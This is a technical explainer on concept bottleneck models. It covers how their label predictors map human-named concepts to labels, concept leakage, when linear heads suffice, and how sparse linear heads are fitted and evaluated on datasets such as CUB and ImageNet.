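# Label predictors in concept bottleneck models and how readable they are

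## How a concept bottleneck model turns concepts into a label

A concept bottleneck model classifies an input in two stages. The first stage scores the raw input, such as a photograph, on a list of concepts that a person can name, such as "yellow" or "has a hooked beak". The second stage computes the final label from those scores alone. If x is the input and y the label, the model is y = f(g(x)), where g is the concept predictor and f is the label predictor, or head.

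*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave these models their name and current form. Its method converts an ordinary neural network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training loss that ties each unit to its concept. Training therefore needs examples that people have labelled with both the concepts and the answer, but the finished model needs only the input. Systems with the same layout were recognising faces and animals by 2009, but networks that predicted labels directly from pixels soon became more accurate. The paper brought the concept layer back so that people could inspect and change the concepts behind a prediction. For example, a radiologist who disagrees with a model's grade for a knee x-ray can check whether the model detected a bone spur and see what the grade would be without one.

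A toy case from Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, shows the parts. The task is to decide whether a fruit is a banana from three concepts, "soft", "round" and "yellow", and their rule for it is "not round and yellow". Softness drops out, because bananas can be soft or hard. Suppose that g processes a photograph of a banana and produces these scores (the numbers are invented):

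| Concept | Logit | Probability | True/false value | Weight in a linear head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "soft" | 1.4 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| "round" | −2.2 | 0.10 | 0 | −4 |
| "yellow" | 3.0 | 0.95 | 1 | +4 |

One possible head applies the rule to the true/false values. The fruit is yellow and not round, so the head labels it a banana. Another head computes a weighted sum of the probabilities. With the weights in the last column and a constant of −2, the total is 4 × 0.95 − 4 × 0.10 − 2 = 1.4, and a positive total means "banana". The two heads agree on all eight combinations of true/false values for the three concepts. Both also mislabel a yellow pepper as a banana, because it is yellow and not round. No choice of f can fix this, because the three concepts do not contain the information that separates the pepper from the banana. Researchers call such a concept set incomplete.

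### Soft concepts, hard concepts and embeddings

The logits in the table are the raw, unbounded scores that g produces. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), maps each logit z to a value between 0 and 1, which serves as an estimated probability that the concept is present. A head can take soft concepts, which are continuous scores (logits or probabilities), or hard concepts, which are the true/false values left after thresholding, usually at a probability of 0.5. If a banana scores 0.95 on "yellow" and a lemon scores 0.99, both become 1 after thresholding, but a head that takes soft concepts can use the difference.

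In some models, the head receives more than one number per concept. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) represents each concept as a vector, called a concept embedding. For each concept, the network computes two vectors, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and uses both to estimate the probability p that the concept is present. The embedding is the mixture p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻, and the head receives all the concept embeddings joined end to end.

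Embeddings let the model keep its accuracy when the concept list is incomplete, but they make the label predictor harder to read. An embedding for "yellow" might begin 2.3, 0.3, −3.5, and as Barbiero and colleagues point out, none of those entries has a meaning of its own. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use a linear head that assigns weights to these entries, so no single weight measures the importance of yellowness, though they describe the head as interpretable.

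### Interventions

In an intervention, a person replaces a predicted concept value and the head recomputes the label. Suppose someone photographs the banana end-on and g gives "round" a probability of 0.90. The weighted sum falls to 3.8 − 3.6 − 2 = −1.8, and the model rejects the banana. If a person who can see the fruit sets "round" to 0, the sum rises to 1.8 and the model accepts the banana without any retraining. People can also use interventions to explore what-if questions. In an example from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, changing only the size of a black bird with a black beak from "medium" to "large" may change the label from crow to raven.

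How a user intervenes on a concept depends on what the head receives. If it receives probabilities or hard concepts, the user sets the value to 0 or 1. Logits have no natural value for "true", so Koh and colleagues set the logit to its 95th percentile over the training data when the concept is present and to its 5th percentile when it is absent. With concept embeddings, setting p to 1 or 0 gives the head the whole "present" or "absent" vector.

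In their knee x-ray experiment, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. They also warn that an intervention changes a number inside the model and does not show cause and effect in the patient. Swelling, for example, may help predict arthritis without causing it.

### What the head receives in training

Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the two stages. In independent training, f learns from the true concept values that people annotated, and receives g's predictions only after training. In sequential training, g is trained first and then frozen, and f learns from its predictions, including the errors. In joint training, f and g are trained together, so the label loss can also change the concept scores to make them more useful for predicting the label.

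### Leakage

Concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained g on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using images of handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. Half the digits were odd and half were even. Both concepts were false for every image, so they held no information about whether a digit was odd or even. The researchers then froze g and trained a small network to predict odd or even from the two probabilities. It reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They explain the result by noting that a soft score depends on how far an image lies from the concept's boundary, so it also records roughly where the image lies relative to the others.

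This is called leakage, where the concept scores give the head information about the label that is not part of what the concepts mean. Sequential training did not prevent it here, even though g never received odd/even labels. Joint training allows more leakage. In a second experiment, the label depended on three independent concepts, and the team gave a jointly trained model only two of them. The model's scores for those two concepts also carried information about the third, so it ranked positive cases above negative ones almost perfectly (a score of 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). A network given the true values of the same two concepts scored 0.875.

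Two formal definitions of leakage are in use, and both use mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as I(y; ĉ | c), the information that the soft scores ĉ add about the label y beyond what the hard concepts c provide. In the digit experiment, the true concepts never vary, so knowing them leaves the full one bit of uncertainty about whether a digit is odd or even. An accuracy of 69% therefore implies a leak of at least 0.1 bit.

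*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines leakage for each concept. Task leakage occurs when a concept's representation contains more information about the label than the true concept does, and inter-concept leakage occurs when it contains more information about another concept than the true concept does. The paper also counts side channels as a source of leakage. A side channel is any path by which information from the input reaches the label without passing through the concepts. Side channels also weaken interventions. If a person corrects "round" while a side channel still carries the fruit's shape, the label predictor receives the old evidence along with the correction, and the two conflict.

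Thresholding removes much, but perhaps not all, of the extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless, randomly drawn hard concepts can capture more about the images than one would expect.

Most of the field treats leakage as a defect. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign as long as interventions still work, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model with no leakage must then lose accuracy. According to the paper, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing.

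That last point seems too strong about the head. A head that uses clean but incomplete concepts makes more mistakes, but its weights still show exactly how it gets from concepts to a label. When the concept scores leak other information, a large weight on "yellow" may have little to do with yellowness, even if interventions work well. So the argument is persuasive for correcting a model, but much less so for understanding how it chooses a label.

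### Following one prediction, or all of them

The survey *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes two degrees of readability. Local interpretability means a person can understand the reasons for one specific decision, and global interpretability means a person can follow the reasoning that leads to every possible outcome. The survey's standard example of a globally interpretable model is a decision tree.

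A label predictor is locally readable if a person can follow how the concept scores of one input produced its label. Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024) note in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* that researchers consider even an opaque network locally readable in this role, because a person can change concepts one at a time and see how the label changes. A label predictor is globally readable if a person can know in advance how it treats any input. People can then check the model before using it, for example by proving that it never outputs "apple" when the concept "blue" is true.

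A rule-based model can offer both a local and a global reading. In *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025), the local reading is the rule the model selects for one input, and the global reading is the stored list of every rule it could select.

With three hard concepts, the distinction hardly matters, because one can run all eight combinations through any head, however opaque, and list the outputs in a table. With 112 hard concepts, the table would have 2^112 rows, about 5 × 10^33, and with soft concepts, no finite table can cover every possible input. In both cases, global readability has to come from the form of f.

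### The bird dataset

The figure of 112 comes from CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), the dataset used in most experiments on label predictors. It contains 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, and the task is to name the species. Crowdworkers who were not birding experts marked each photograph for 312 yes/no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Their marks are noisy. For the same species, one person might record a red belly and another a reddish-brown one.

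Koh and colleagues cleaned the marks in two steps that later work has largely kept. They first took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is marked as having them. They then dropped every attribute present in fewer than 10 species, which left 112. The vote removes differences between males and females and between young and adult birds, and it gives a bird its species' belly colour even when the belly is out of view.

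These choices make the label unusually easy to predict from the concepts. After the vote, all the training birds of one species share one list of concept values, so a head trained on true concepts sees at most 200 different lists. If no two species share a list, a linear layer can always tell them apart by scoring each species on how many concepts match. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore treat the 112 concepts as a complete description of the task. Few real sets of concepts separate the classes this cleanly, and a head that does well on CUB may do so partly because of the vote.

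### The first heads and the problem they left

In their 2020 experiments, Koh and colleagues made the head f a single linear layer for CUB and a small, opaque neural network for knee x-rays. The x-ray model predicts a severity grade from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and its head has three layers, the first two 50 units wide. Later overviews tend to mention only the linear head. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers, lists the 2020 model as linear, as does *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026).

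Koh and colleagues also tried a linear head on the x-rays. Its accuracy before any intervention was about the same, but interventions helped less, and the researchers could not say why.

The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy in the best concept bottleneck model. That model misclassified 19.9% of the test birds, compared with 17.5% for a standard network of the same design without concept training, and it did slightly better than the standard network on the x-rays. The 19.9% came from joint training, whereas sequential and independent training, which do not let the label loss reshape the concepts, gave error rates of about 24%.

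Such a gap can lead a designer to make f more powerful. A small network can express "exactly one of these two concepts is true", which a weighted sum cannot. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) observe in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* that f is commonly a two-layer network, even though it is supposed to be interpretable. The one they use as a baseline on CUB has about 60,000 parameters. Debot and colleagues argue that linear heads are too weak for complex tasks, that decision trees do not fit into ordinary joint training because they are not differentiable, and that neural heads are black boxes.

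Whether a concept bottleneck model is readable therefore depends on the label predictor f as well as on the concepts. If f is opaque, a person can see which concepts went into the decision but not how the model combined them, even if the concepts are accurate. If the concept scores leak information beyond the concepts themselves, even a one-line rule can mislead. A simple form doesn't guarantee readability either. A linear head for CUB has 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights before pruning, so some researchers count only the nonzero weights per class.

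Linear layers are by far the most common label predictors in the survey by Knab and colleagues, and small neural networks are the usual alternative. The other main types are decision trees, logic rules, and hybrids that pass difficult inputs to a black-box model. Designers can extract logic rules from a trained network, generate them for each example, or learn them as a fixed set.

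## Finding out whether a linear predictor is enough

A linear layer is the simplest of the common label predictors, so a designer should check whether it is less accurate than the alternatives before replacing it with something harder to read. To do this, the designer trains several increasingly expressive predictors on the same hard concepts: a linear layer, a decision tree, boosted trees and a neural network. Boosted trees are a long series of small trees whose outputs are added together, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The designer also trains a black box, an ordinary network that predicts the label directly from the input, and compares the accuracy of all the models.

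If the trees or the network clearly beat the linear head, the concepts contain information that the linear head cannot use. If all the heads score about the same and the black box scores higher, a more powerful head will not help, because the label depends on something the concepts leave out.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, recommend much the same procedure, starting with a linear head on the concept values that people annotated. Their experiments also show why testing one head is not enough. On dSprites, a set of synthetic images of simple shapes, they made the label depend on extra products of concepts, and a linear head's accuracy fell from 100% to 81%. In a separate test, a small neural network's accuracy fell from 100% to 75% when they removed two of the five concepts. A designer could not tell from either score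 alone whether the head was too simple or concepts were missing.

The test should use hard concepts, because leakage through soft scores can hide both an overly simple label predictor and missing concepts. Parisini and colleagues measured more leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons when the predictor was too simple, and in 14 of 15 when concepts were missing.

### Two kinds of gap

Debot and colleagues ran such a comparison while testing their own model, which selects a logic rule for each input. Every head received concepts thresholded at 50%. The scores are percentages, averaged over three runs:

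| Head | Digit addition | Addition without "0" and "1" | Coloured digits | CelebA | Reviews | CUB (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.00 | 0.00 | 99.07 | 49.02 | 45.15 | 50.60 |
| Decision tree | 96.73 | 77.63 | 99.44 | 49.60 | 83.15 | 51.83 |
| Boosted trees | 96.73 | 76.54 | 99.44 | 50.39 | 83.80 | 62.97 |
| Neural network | 97.41 | 72.51 | 99.42 | 50.29 | 83.70 | 55.83 |
| Black box | 83.26 | 83.26 | 99.19 | 65.33 | 88.67 | 64.07 |

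Except on CUB, the measure is subset accuracy, which counts an input as correct only if all the model's outputs for it are correct.

In the coloured-digit task, the model classifies one handwritten digit, shown in red or green, as odd or even. A linear head is enough because each digit has its own concept, so the even digits can have positive weights and the odd ones negative weights.

In digit addition, the input is a pair of handwritten digits, the concepts are the ten possible values of each digit, and the label is the sum, from 0 to 18. The tree and the network score about 97%, while the linear head scores zero, so the concepts are sufficient to predict the sum and the problem is in the linear head.

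In the second column, Debot and colleagues removed the concepts for 0 and 1, which lowers the accuracy of the tree and the network too. A head can no longer distinguish 0 from 1, so it cannot distinguish 0 + 5 from 1 + 5. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, the 64 without a 0 or a 1 are unaffected. Another 32 contain one such digit, and the head can get half of them right by guessing. In the last four, both digits are 0 or 1, and the best guess is a sum of 1, which is right for two. If all pairs are equally common, no head can exceed 64 + 16 + 2 = 82% accuracy, and the tree's 78% is close to that limit.

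CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 yes/no attributes. Debot and colleagues used three of the attributes as labels (wavy hair, black hair and male) and the other 37 as concepts. All four heads score between 49% and 50.4%, well below the black box's 65%. Replacing the linear layer with a network adds only about one point, so a designer who did so here would lose readability for little gain.

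A shared gap can come from errors in the predicted concepts as well as from missing concepts. The concept predictors got only about 88% of the CelebA concepts right, and those errors affect every head. To separate the two causes, a designer can fit the same heads to the true concept values. If the gap closes, errors from the concept predictor g caused it. On digit addition, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones raised the network's score from 97% to 100%, so its remaining errors came from misread digits.

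Comparing the heads on true concepts is also worthwhile, because predicted concepts can hide a difference between them. On Koh and colleagues' knee x-rays, the neural head outperformed the linear one only after interventions replaced predicted concepts with true ones.

### What a linear head cannot express

Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end and is lit when exactly one switch is up. Let a and b be 1 if the corresponding switch is up and 0 otherwise. A linear head computes w₁a + w₂b + k and predicts "lit" if the total is positive. To be right in all four cases, it has to meet four conditions:

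| a | b | Lit? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | k ≤ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | w₁ + k > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | w₂ + k > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | no | w₁ + w₂ + k ≤ 0 |

Adding the two "yes" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2k > 0, and adding the two "no" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2k ≤ 0. These inequalities contradict each other, so no choice of weights works, and a linear head can get at most three of the four cases right.

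This function is called exclusive or (XOR). A yes/no label is linearly separable if some weighted sum is positive for all the "yes" cases and for none of the "no" cases. "Both", "either" and "at least three of these five" are all linearly separable. Of the 16 possible yes/no functions of two concepts, only XOR and its opposite are not linearly separable. The separable share drops quickly as concepts are added, to 104 of 256 functions of three concepts and 1,882 of 65,536 functions of four.

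These counts make linear heads look worse than they are in practice, because people tend to choose concepts that are each evidence for or against a label. Parisini and colleagues wanted to use CUB and a set of skin-lesion images to test a case where a linear head is too simple, but could not, because a linear head on the true concepts was already almost perfect on both.

If a linear head fails because two concepts interact, a designer can sometimes keep the head linear by adding a concept for their combination. With a third concept for "both switches up", the sum a + b − 2 × (both up) − 0.5 is positive exactly when the lamp is lit. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, suggest this remedy for interactions in general. It works well for one or two known interactions but is harder to apply when the interactions are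 unknown, because 112 concepts have 6,216 possible pairs.

### Why the linear head scored zero on digit addition

The zero in the table depends on the output layer as well as on the linear form. According to their appendix, Debot and colleagues gave the linear head a separate sigmoid for each label. The head therefore has 19 yes/no outputs, one per sum, and its prediction is correct only if all 19 are correct.

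The score for the output "the sum is 9" is a weight for the first digit, plus a weight for the second, plus a constant. It has to be positive for 4 + 5 and 5 + 4, but not for 4 + 4 and 5 + 5. The two "yes" cases use the same four weights as the two "no" cases, so their totals are equal, which is the same contradiction as in the staircase lamp example. The same argument rules out every sum from 1 to 17. Only 0 and 18 are linearly separable, because each comes from only one pair of digits.

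A head that cannot separate the cases perfectly can still get some of them right. But if all pairs of digits are equally common, the best-fitting output for the sum 9 gives every pair a probability of 10%, because whatever the first digit is, one second digit in ten makes the sum 9. For a smaller sum s, the best fit is 1/(s + 1) for every pair of digits from 0 to s, and the sums above 9 mirror this. The outputs for sums 1 to 17 therefore never rise above 50%, so the head predicts "no" for all of them. At best it could get 0 + 0 and 9 + 9 right, which is 2% of the pairs, and the trained head missed both.

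A softmax output layer removes the problem. It turns the 19 scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the highest score wins. Let the digits be a and b, and give each sum s the logit

2s(a + b) − s².

For 3 + 4, the logits for 6, 7 and 8 are 48, 49 and 48, so the predictor picks 7. This works for every pair because the logit for a sum s equals (a + b)² − (a + b − s)². The first term is the same for all 19 sums, and the second is smallest when s is the true sum. The logit is also linear in the concepts. In the logit for 7, "first digit is 3" has a weight of 2 × 7 × 3 = 42, "second digit is 4" has a weight of 56, and the constant is −49, which add up to 49.

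So a linear head can add two digits perfectly whenever the concepts are right. The gap in the first column shows only that 19 separate linear yes/no decisions are too weak for this task, not that addition needs a tree or a network. When exactly one label can be correct, a designer should try a softmax before ruling out a linear head.

The formula for a label can be just as misleading about whether a linear predictor is enough. In the original dSprites task of Parisini and colleagues, the label is one of eight classes and its formula multiplies concepts together, yet a linear classifier got essentially every case right. Its accuracy fell to 81% only after they added further products.

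### Gaps that come from training or scoring

The CUB column adds only weak evidence against linear heads. The scores are AUC, the probability that a head ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50 is chance and the linear head learned almost nothing. Yet a linear head is nearly perfect on the true CUB concepts, so the problem must be in the predicted concepts or the training. The concept predictors were right about 86% of the time, compared with about 97% for Koh and colleagues. Debot and colleagues also kept only the first 10 species as labels, and each appears in about one photograph in 200, so always predicting "no" for a species is right 99.5% of the time. To counter this, they gave positive examples a weight of 200 when they trained the boosted trees, but they report no such weight for the other three heads. The boosted trees' lead of 11 points over the single tree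 may come from that weight.

The reviews task is to classify a review as positive or negative from concepts such as good food or bad service. The linear head scores 45% and the other heads about 83%, but the linear head's reported spread across three runs is 30 points, compared with 0.3 or less for the others. A head that could not express the rule should fail by a similar amount in every run. The large spread suggests that training sometimes went wrong, and a designer should fix the training before drawing any conclusion about the form of f.

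Decision trees can also fail, because the usual algorithm for building them is greedy. At each step it splits on the concept that best separates the labels by itself. For the staircase lamp, knowing the position of one switch leaves the chance of "lit" at one half, so neither switch looks useful, and in a long list of concepts the algorithm may well split on something irrelevant. Schwartz and colleagues left three benchmark datasets of this kind out of their averages because greedy splitting is known to fail on them. A slower algorithm that searches for the best whole tree did better on those datasets. If a greedy tree scores badly and a network scores well, a good tree may still exist.

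The black box can also be a poor baseline. On digit addition it scored 83%, with an uncertainty of almost 9 points, well below the tree with all the concepts. Without the concepts for 0 and 1, the tree scored 78%, only 5 points below the black box. Concept embeddings, which let extra information from the image reach the head, scored 93% on the same task. Their 15-point lead over the tree is a better estimate of the accuracy lost when those concepts are missing.

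### Soft and continuous concepts

A linear head that does well on hard concepts can still be too simple for soft ones. A hard concept has only two values, so a single weight can represent any effect it has on its own, and the head is too simple only when concepts interact. A soft concept can also have a nonlinear effect on its own, which a single weight can't represent.

Bénard and colleagues studied such curves with a head that adds up one curve per concept, with no interactions between concepts. They obtained the curves from boosted trees and the concept scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a phrase. The typical curve was flat at low scores, rose or fell sharply around a threshold, and was flat again at high scores. On aerial photographs of 45 kinds of scene, this head reached 82% accuracy with about three concepts per class, compared with 67% for a linear head.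 With ten concepts per class, the linear head did about as well, reaching 88%.

The linear head may become less readable as it catches up. Bénard and colleagues argue that it compensates for its wrong shape by using correlated but irrelevant concepts. On another set of aerial images, it counted "streetlights and road signs" as evidence for a sea or lake. The curves are not always better, though. On CUB, which has about 30 images per species, the linear head led 44% to 40% at five concepts per class.

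A designer does not have to use a neural head even when it really is more accurate than a linear one. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) compared linear, logical, symbolic and neural heads on several datasets, and neural heads rarely gave the best balance of accuracy and simplicity. In one task, predicting the horizontal position of a pendulum from its angle, formulas built only from addition, subtraction and multiplication had an average error of 2.12, compared with 0.46 for a neural head. When the search for formulas could also use functions such as sine, it found one close to 8 sin θ + 10, where θ is the angle. This formula also had an error of 0.46, with 6 terms and operators compared with the network's 706.

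## Fitting a sparse linear predictor

Even when a linear head is accurate enough, it can have too many weights to read. One widely used concept bottleneck model for ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, uses about 4,500 concepts, so a full linear head has about 4.5 million weights. The standard remedy is to train the head with a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero, leaving about 5 to 30 nonzero weights per class.

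### The procedure

1. Freeze the concept predictor g, run it over the training images and store the concept logits.
2. Standardise each concept by subtracting its mean over the training set and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. Choose a penalty strength λ and find the weights W and constants b that minimise

   cross-entropy + λ[(1 − α)½‖W‖² + α‖W‖₁].

4. Repeat this for a series of smaller and smaller values of λ, starting from one so large that every weight is zero.
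5. Pick the head whose number of nonzero weights per class is closest to the target, and zero its smallest weights until the number is exact.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is low when the head gives the correct class a high probability. ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights (the L2 term) and ‖W‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values (the L1 term). Statisticians call the mixture of the two the elastic net, and α sets the proportions. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) use α = 0.99 in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, so their penalty is almost entirely the L1 term.

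Standardising matters because the penalty depends on the size of each weight. If the logits for "yellow" varied ten times as much as those for "round", "yellow" would need a weight only a tenth as large to have the same effect, and would avoid most of the penalty. Standardising also shifts zero to the average logit for the training images. Explanations usually show a negative standardised logit for "yellow" as "NOT yellow".

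With g frozen, the penalised loss is convex and has a single best W, so the result does not depend on a random starting point, whereas a neural head's result can.

The usual solver, GLM-SAGA, alternates between a gradient step, which improves the fit to the data, and a shrinking step, which moves every weight a fixed distance towards zero, or sets it to zero if it would cross. *Take 5* (2023) describes the second step as clipping small entries after each update to ensure real sparsity. Ordinary gradient descent on the same loss would tend to leave thousands of weights at small nonzero values like 0.0003.

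The series of heads from step 4 is called the regularisation path. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) uses 50 values of λ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from the largest down to 1/500 of it, each about 12% smaller than the last. As λ falls, concepts enter the head, starting with the one most strongly related to a class.

There are two common ways to choose a point on the path. Srivastava and colleagues set a limit, usually five concepts per class, so that a person can check every concept behind a decision. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) uses the sparsest head whose validation accuracy is within 5% of the best. The second rule limits the loss of accuracy but can leave a class with many concepts.

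### Why the L1 term gives exact zeros

In this example, the data loss for a single weight w is lowest at w = a and rises by ½(w − a)² on either side. The table shows the best weight after adding an L2 penalty of ½λw² or an L1 penalty of λ|w|, with λ = 0.5. The values of a are invented.

| Concept | Favoured by the data | With the L2 penalty | With the L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow" | 4.0 | 2.67 | 3.5 |
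| "round" | −4.0 | −2.67 | −3.5 |
| "soft" | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0 |

The difference comes from the slope of each penalty near zero. The L2 penalty has slope λw, which shrinks with the weight, so it barely pushes a small weight toward zero. The L1 penalty's slope stays at λ however small the weight is. Moving the weight for "soft" away from zero would improve the fit at a rate of at most 0.3 but raise the L1 penalty at a rate of 0.5, so the best value is exactly zero.

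The L1 penalty also shrinks the weights it doesn't set to zero, here from 4.0 to 3.5. It doesn't determine how to divide weight between duplicate concepts. If "yellow" and "yellow skin" always had the same score, weights of 3 and 0 would have the same L1 penalty as 1.5 and 1.5. Adding the L2 term gives the even split a lower total penalty, because 1.5² + 1.5² is less than 3².

### Where the method came from

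Wong and colleagues developed GLM-SAGA to debug image and text classifiers without a concept layer. They froze a trained network and replaced its last layer with a sparse one. Existing solvers struggled at this scale even with a single value of λ, while theirs fitted a whole path of λ values for ImageNet in hours on one graphics processor. For each class, about 20 of the network's 2,048 internal features were enough for an accurate classifier. The sparse layer they chose scored 72.2%, compared with 74.0% for the original layer.

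They also showed why training a sparse head is better than training a full one and displaying only its largest weights. When they kept only the ten largest weights per class, the full head's accuracy fell from 74.0% to 58.5%, while the sparse head's fell only from 72.2% to 69.8%.

The features in that work had no names, so people had to guess their meaning from visualisations. Two kinds of model from 2023 replaced these features with named concepts and kept the sparse head. Post-hoc concept bottleneck models convert a trained network, using example images of each concept or matches between images and text. Label-free concept bottleneck models, the source of the 4,500 concepts above, get their concept list from a language model and use CLIP to score the images, so nobody has to annotate the images.

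A sparse head can still use too many concepts for a short explanation. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class in a label-free model for CUB, 49% of its predictions changed. A list of the top five concepts would therefore have omitted concepts that decided many of the model's predictions.

### The accuracy of five concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues introduced the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class, to compare models at the same sparsity. In their own model, VLG-CBM, a language model lists visual features for each class, and an object detector that accepts free text looks for them in the training images. The detector's bounding boxes become the concept labels used to train g.

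At an NEC of 5, VLG-CBM scored 75.8% on CUB, within a point of the black box's 76.7%, while a label-free model scored 53.5%. On ImageNet, VLG-CBM scored 73.2% and the label-free model scored 60.3%.

Srivastava and colleagues also report that only 0.2% of the head's weights are nonzero on large datasets such as the scene dataset Places365. That percentage depends on the length of the concept list as well as the budget. Five nonzero weights are 0.2% of the total for 2,500 concepts but 4.5% for the 112 concepts usual for CUB, though the explanation is equally short in both cases.

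De Santis, Tong and colleagues found a flaw in how VLG-CBM labels concepts, which casts doubt on its results suggesting that five visual features nearly suffice to identify a bird. The detector looks for each concept only in images of the classes that the language model listed it for. A concept listed for a single species can therefore be positive only in photographs of that species, so learning it is almost the same as learning the species. They replaced every concept with a meaningless phrase such as "bird pizza", and the model still came close to the black box's accuracy with one or two concepts per prediction. When they had the detector check every image for every real concept, accuracy on CUB fell to 69.1% with about five concepts per prediction.

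Their own model, the Mechanistic CBM, takes its concepts from the black box. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the black box's internal features as a larger or smaller set of units of which few are active at once, supplies candidate concepts. GPT-4.1, a model that accepts images and text, names each unit and then labels up to about 1,000 images for it, without restricting the concept to particular classes. A new concept predictor learns from those labels, and the standard procedure fits the head. These are the accuracies, in percent:

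| Dataset | Black box | NEC of 5 | Average over NECs of 5 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (200 bird species) | 76.7 | 72.5 | 73.7 |
| ISIC2018 (7 kinds of skin lesion) | 79.4 | 69.4 | 73.5 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 76.2 | 71.2 | 73.0 |

Limiting the head to five concepts per class lowers accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and allowing more concepts recovers less than half of that loss. The loss is greatest on skin lesions, partly because there are only seven classes, so an NEC of 5 allows at most 35 different concepts. The trained head used 29. De Santis, Tong and colleagues therefore prefer to count the concepts that make up 95% of the total contribution to a class score for a given image. When that count averaged five, the head used 47 concepts and accuracy on skin lesions rose to 72.8%.

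The CUB result is weaker evidence that the concepts are useful than it seems. Srivastava and colleagues also tested a concept layer with random, untrained weights, and it scored 68.9% on CUB at an NEC of 5. They prove a theorem about why random concepts can work well, but on CUB the score must also be partly due to the underlying network, which had already learned to tell the species apart. The Mechanistic CBM uses the same kind of network, and its score of 72.5% is only about halfway between those of the random layer and the black box. On ImageNet the random layer scored 41.5%, so 71.2% is much better evidence that the concepts themselves are useful.

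### Choosing concepts separately for each input

A prediction can depend on thousands of concepts even when each class uses only five, because the head compares every class. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) counted the concepts that had a nonzero score for an image and a nonzero weight for at least one class. By this count, a label-free model used 4,238 of its 4,521 concepts on an average ImageNet image.

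To fix this, they put a gate in front of the linear head. If s is a concept's score for an image, the gate outputs max(0, s − o), where o is an offset that the model learns for each concept. With an offset of 0.6, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.3 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0. A second elastic-net penalty, on the gate's outputs, keeps most of them at zero.

With the gate, the model used an average of 21 of its 3,000 concepts per ImageNet image, and accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 79.0%. The black box reached 80.9%. The gate helped less on CUB, where the model still used 81 of 200 concepts. These concepts come from an automatic search through the network's features, so someone has to look at example images and name them.

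In *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (Du, Dou and colleagues, 2025), each class keeps the same concepts for every image, although the paper also describes its selection of concepts as dynamic. A second network generates each concept's weights for all the classes from the concept's text alone. An operation called sparsemax then subtracts a threshold from the weights for each class and replaces negative results with zero. It sets the threshold so that the remaining weights add up to τ, a value the model learns. For example, the weights 2.0, 1.5 and 0.3 become 0.75, 0.25 and 0 with τ = 1, and 0.4, 0 and 0 with τ = 0.4. A higher τ keeps more concepts under the published algorithm, although the paper's text states the opposite.

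This design lets a user change the concept list without fitting a new head from scratch. With about 30 concepts per class and a large CLIP network, the model scored 80.6% on ImageNet, compared with 84.1% for a head with no limit on concepts. Replacing the whole list with concepts from another language model, without retraining, cut accuracy to 51.7% on ImageNet and from 80.5% to 23.1% on CUB. Du and colleagues report that the model adapts after one more pass through the training data, and advise caution with fine-grained classes.

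The number of concepts can also vary with how hard an image is. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a black-box "teacher" and a large pool of concepts from a sparse autoencoder. In each round it adds the concept that best accounts for the remaining difference between the teacher's outputs and the current head's. This produces a short list in a fixed order, with the most useful concepts generally near the top.

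They then train the head with nested dropout. Each training step picks a random length l, sets every concept after the l-th to zero and updates the head on the rest, so the head learns to work with any number of concepts from the top of the list. For a new image, the model adds concepts in order and stops when its confidence in one class passes a threshold. In their examples, the model needed two concepts to pass 90% confidence for a gorilla and three for a boxer dog. For a polar bear, it needed five to pass 50% and 14 to reach 95%.

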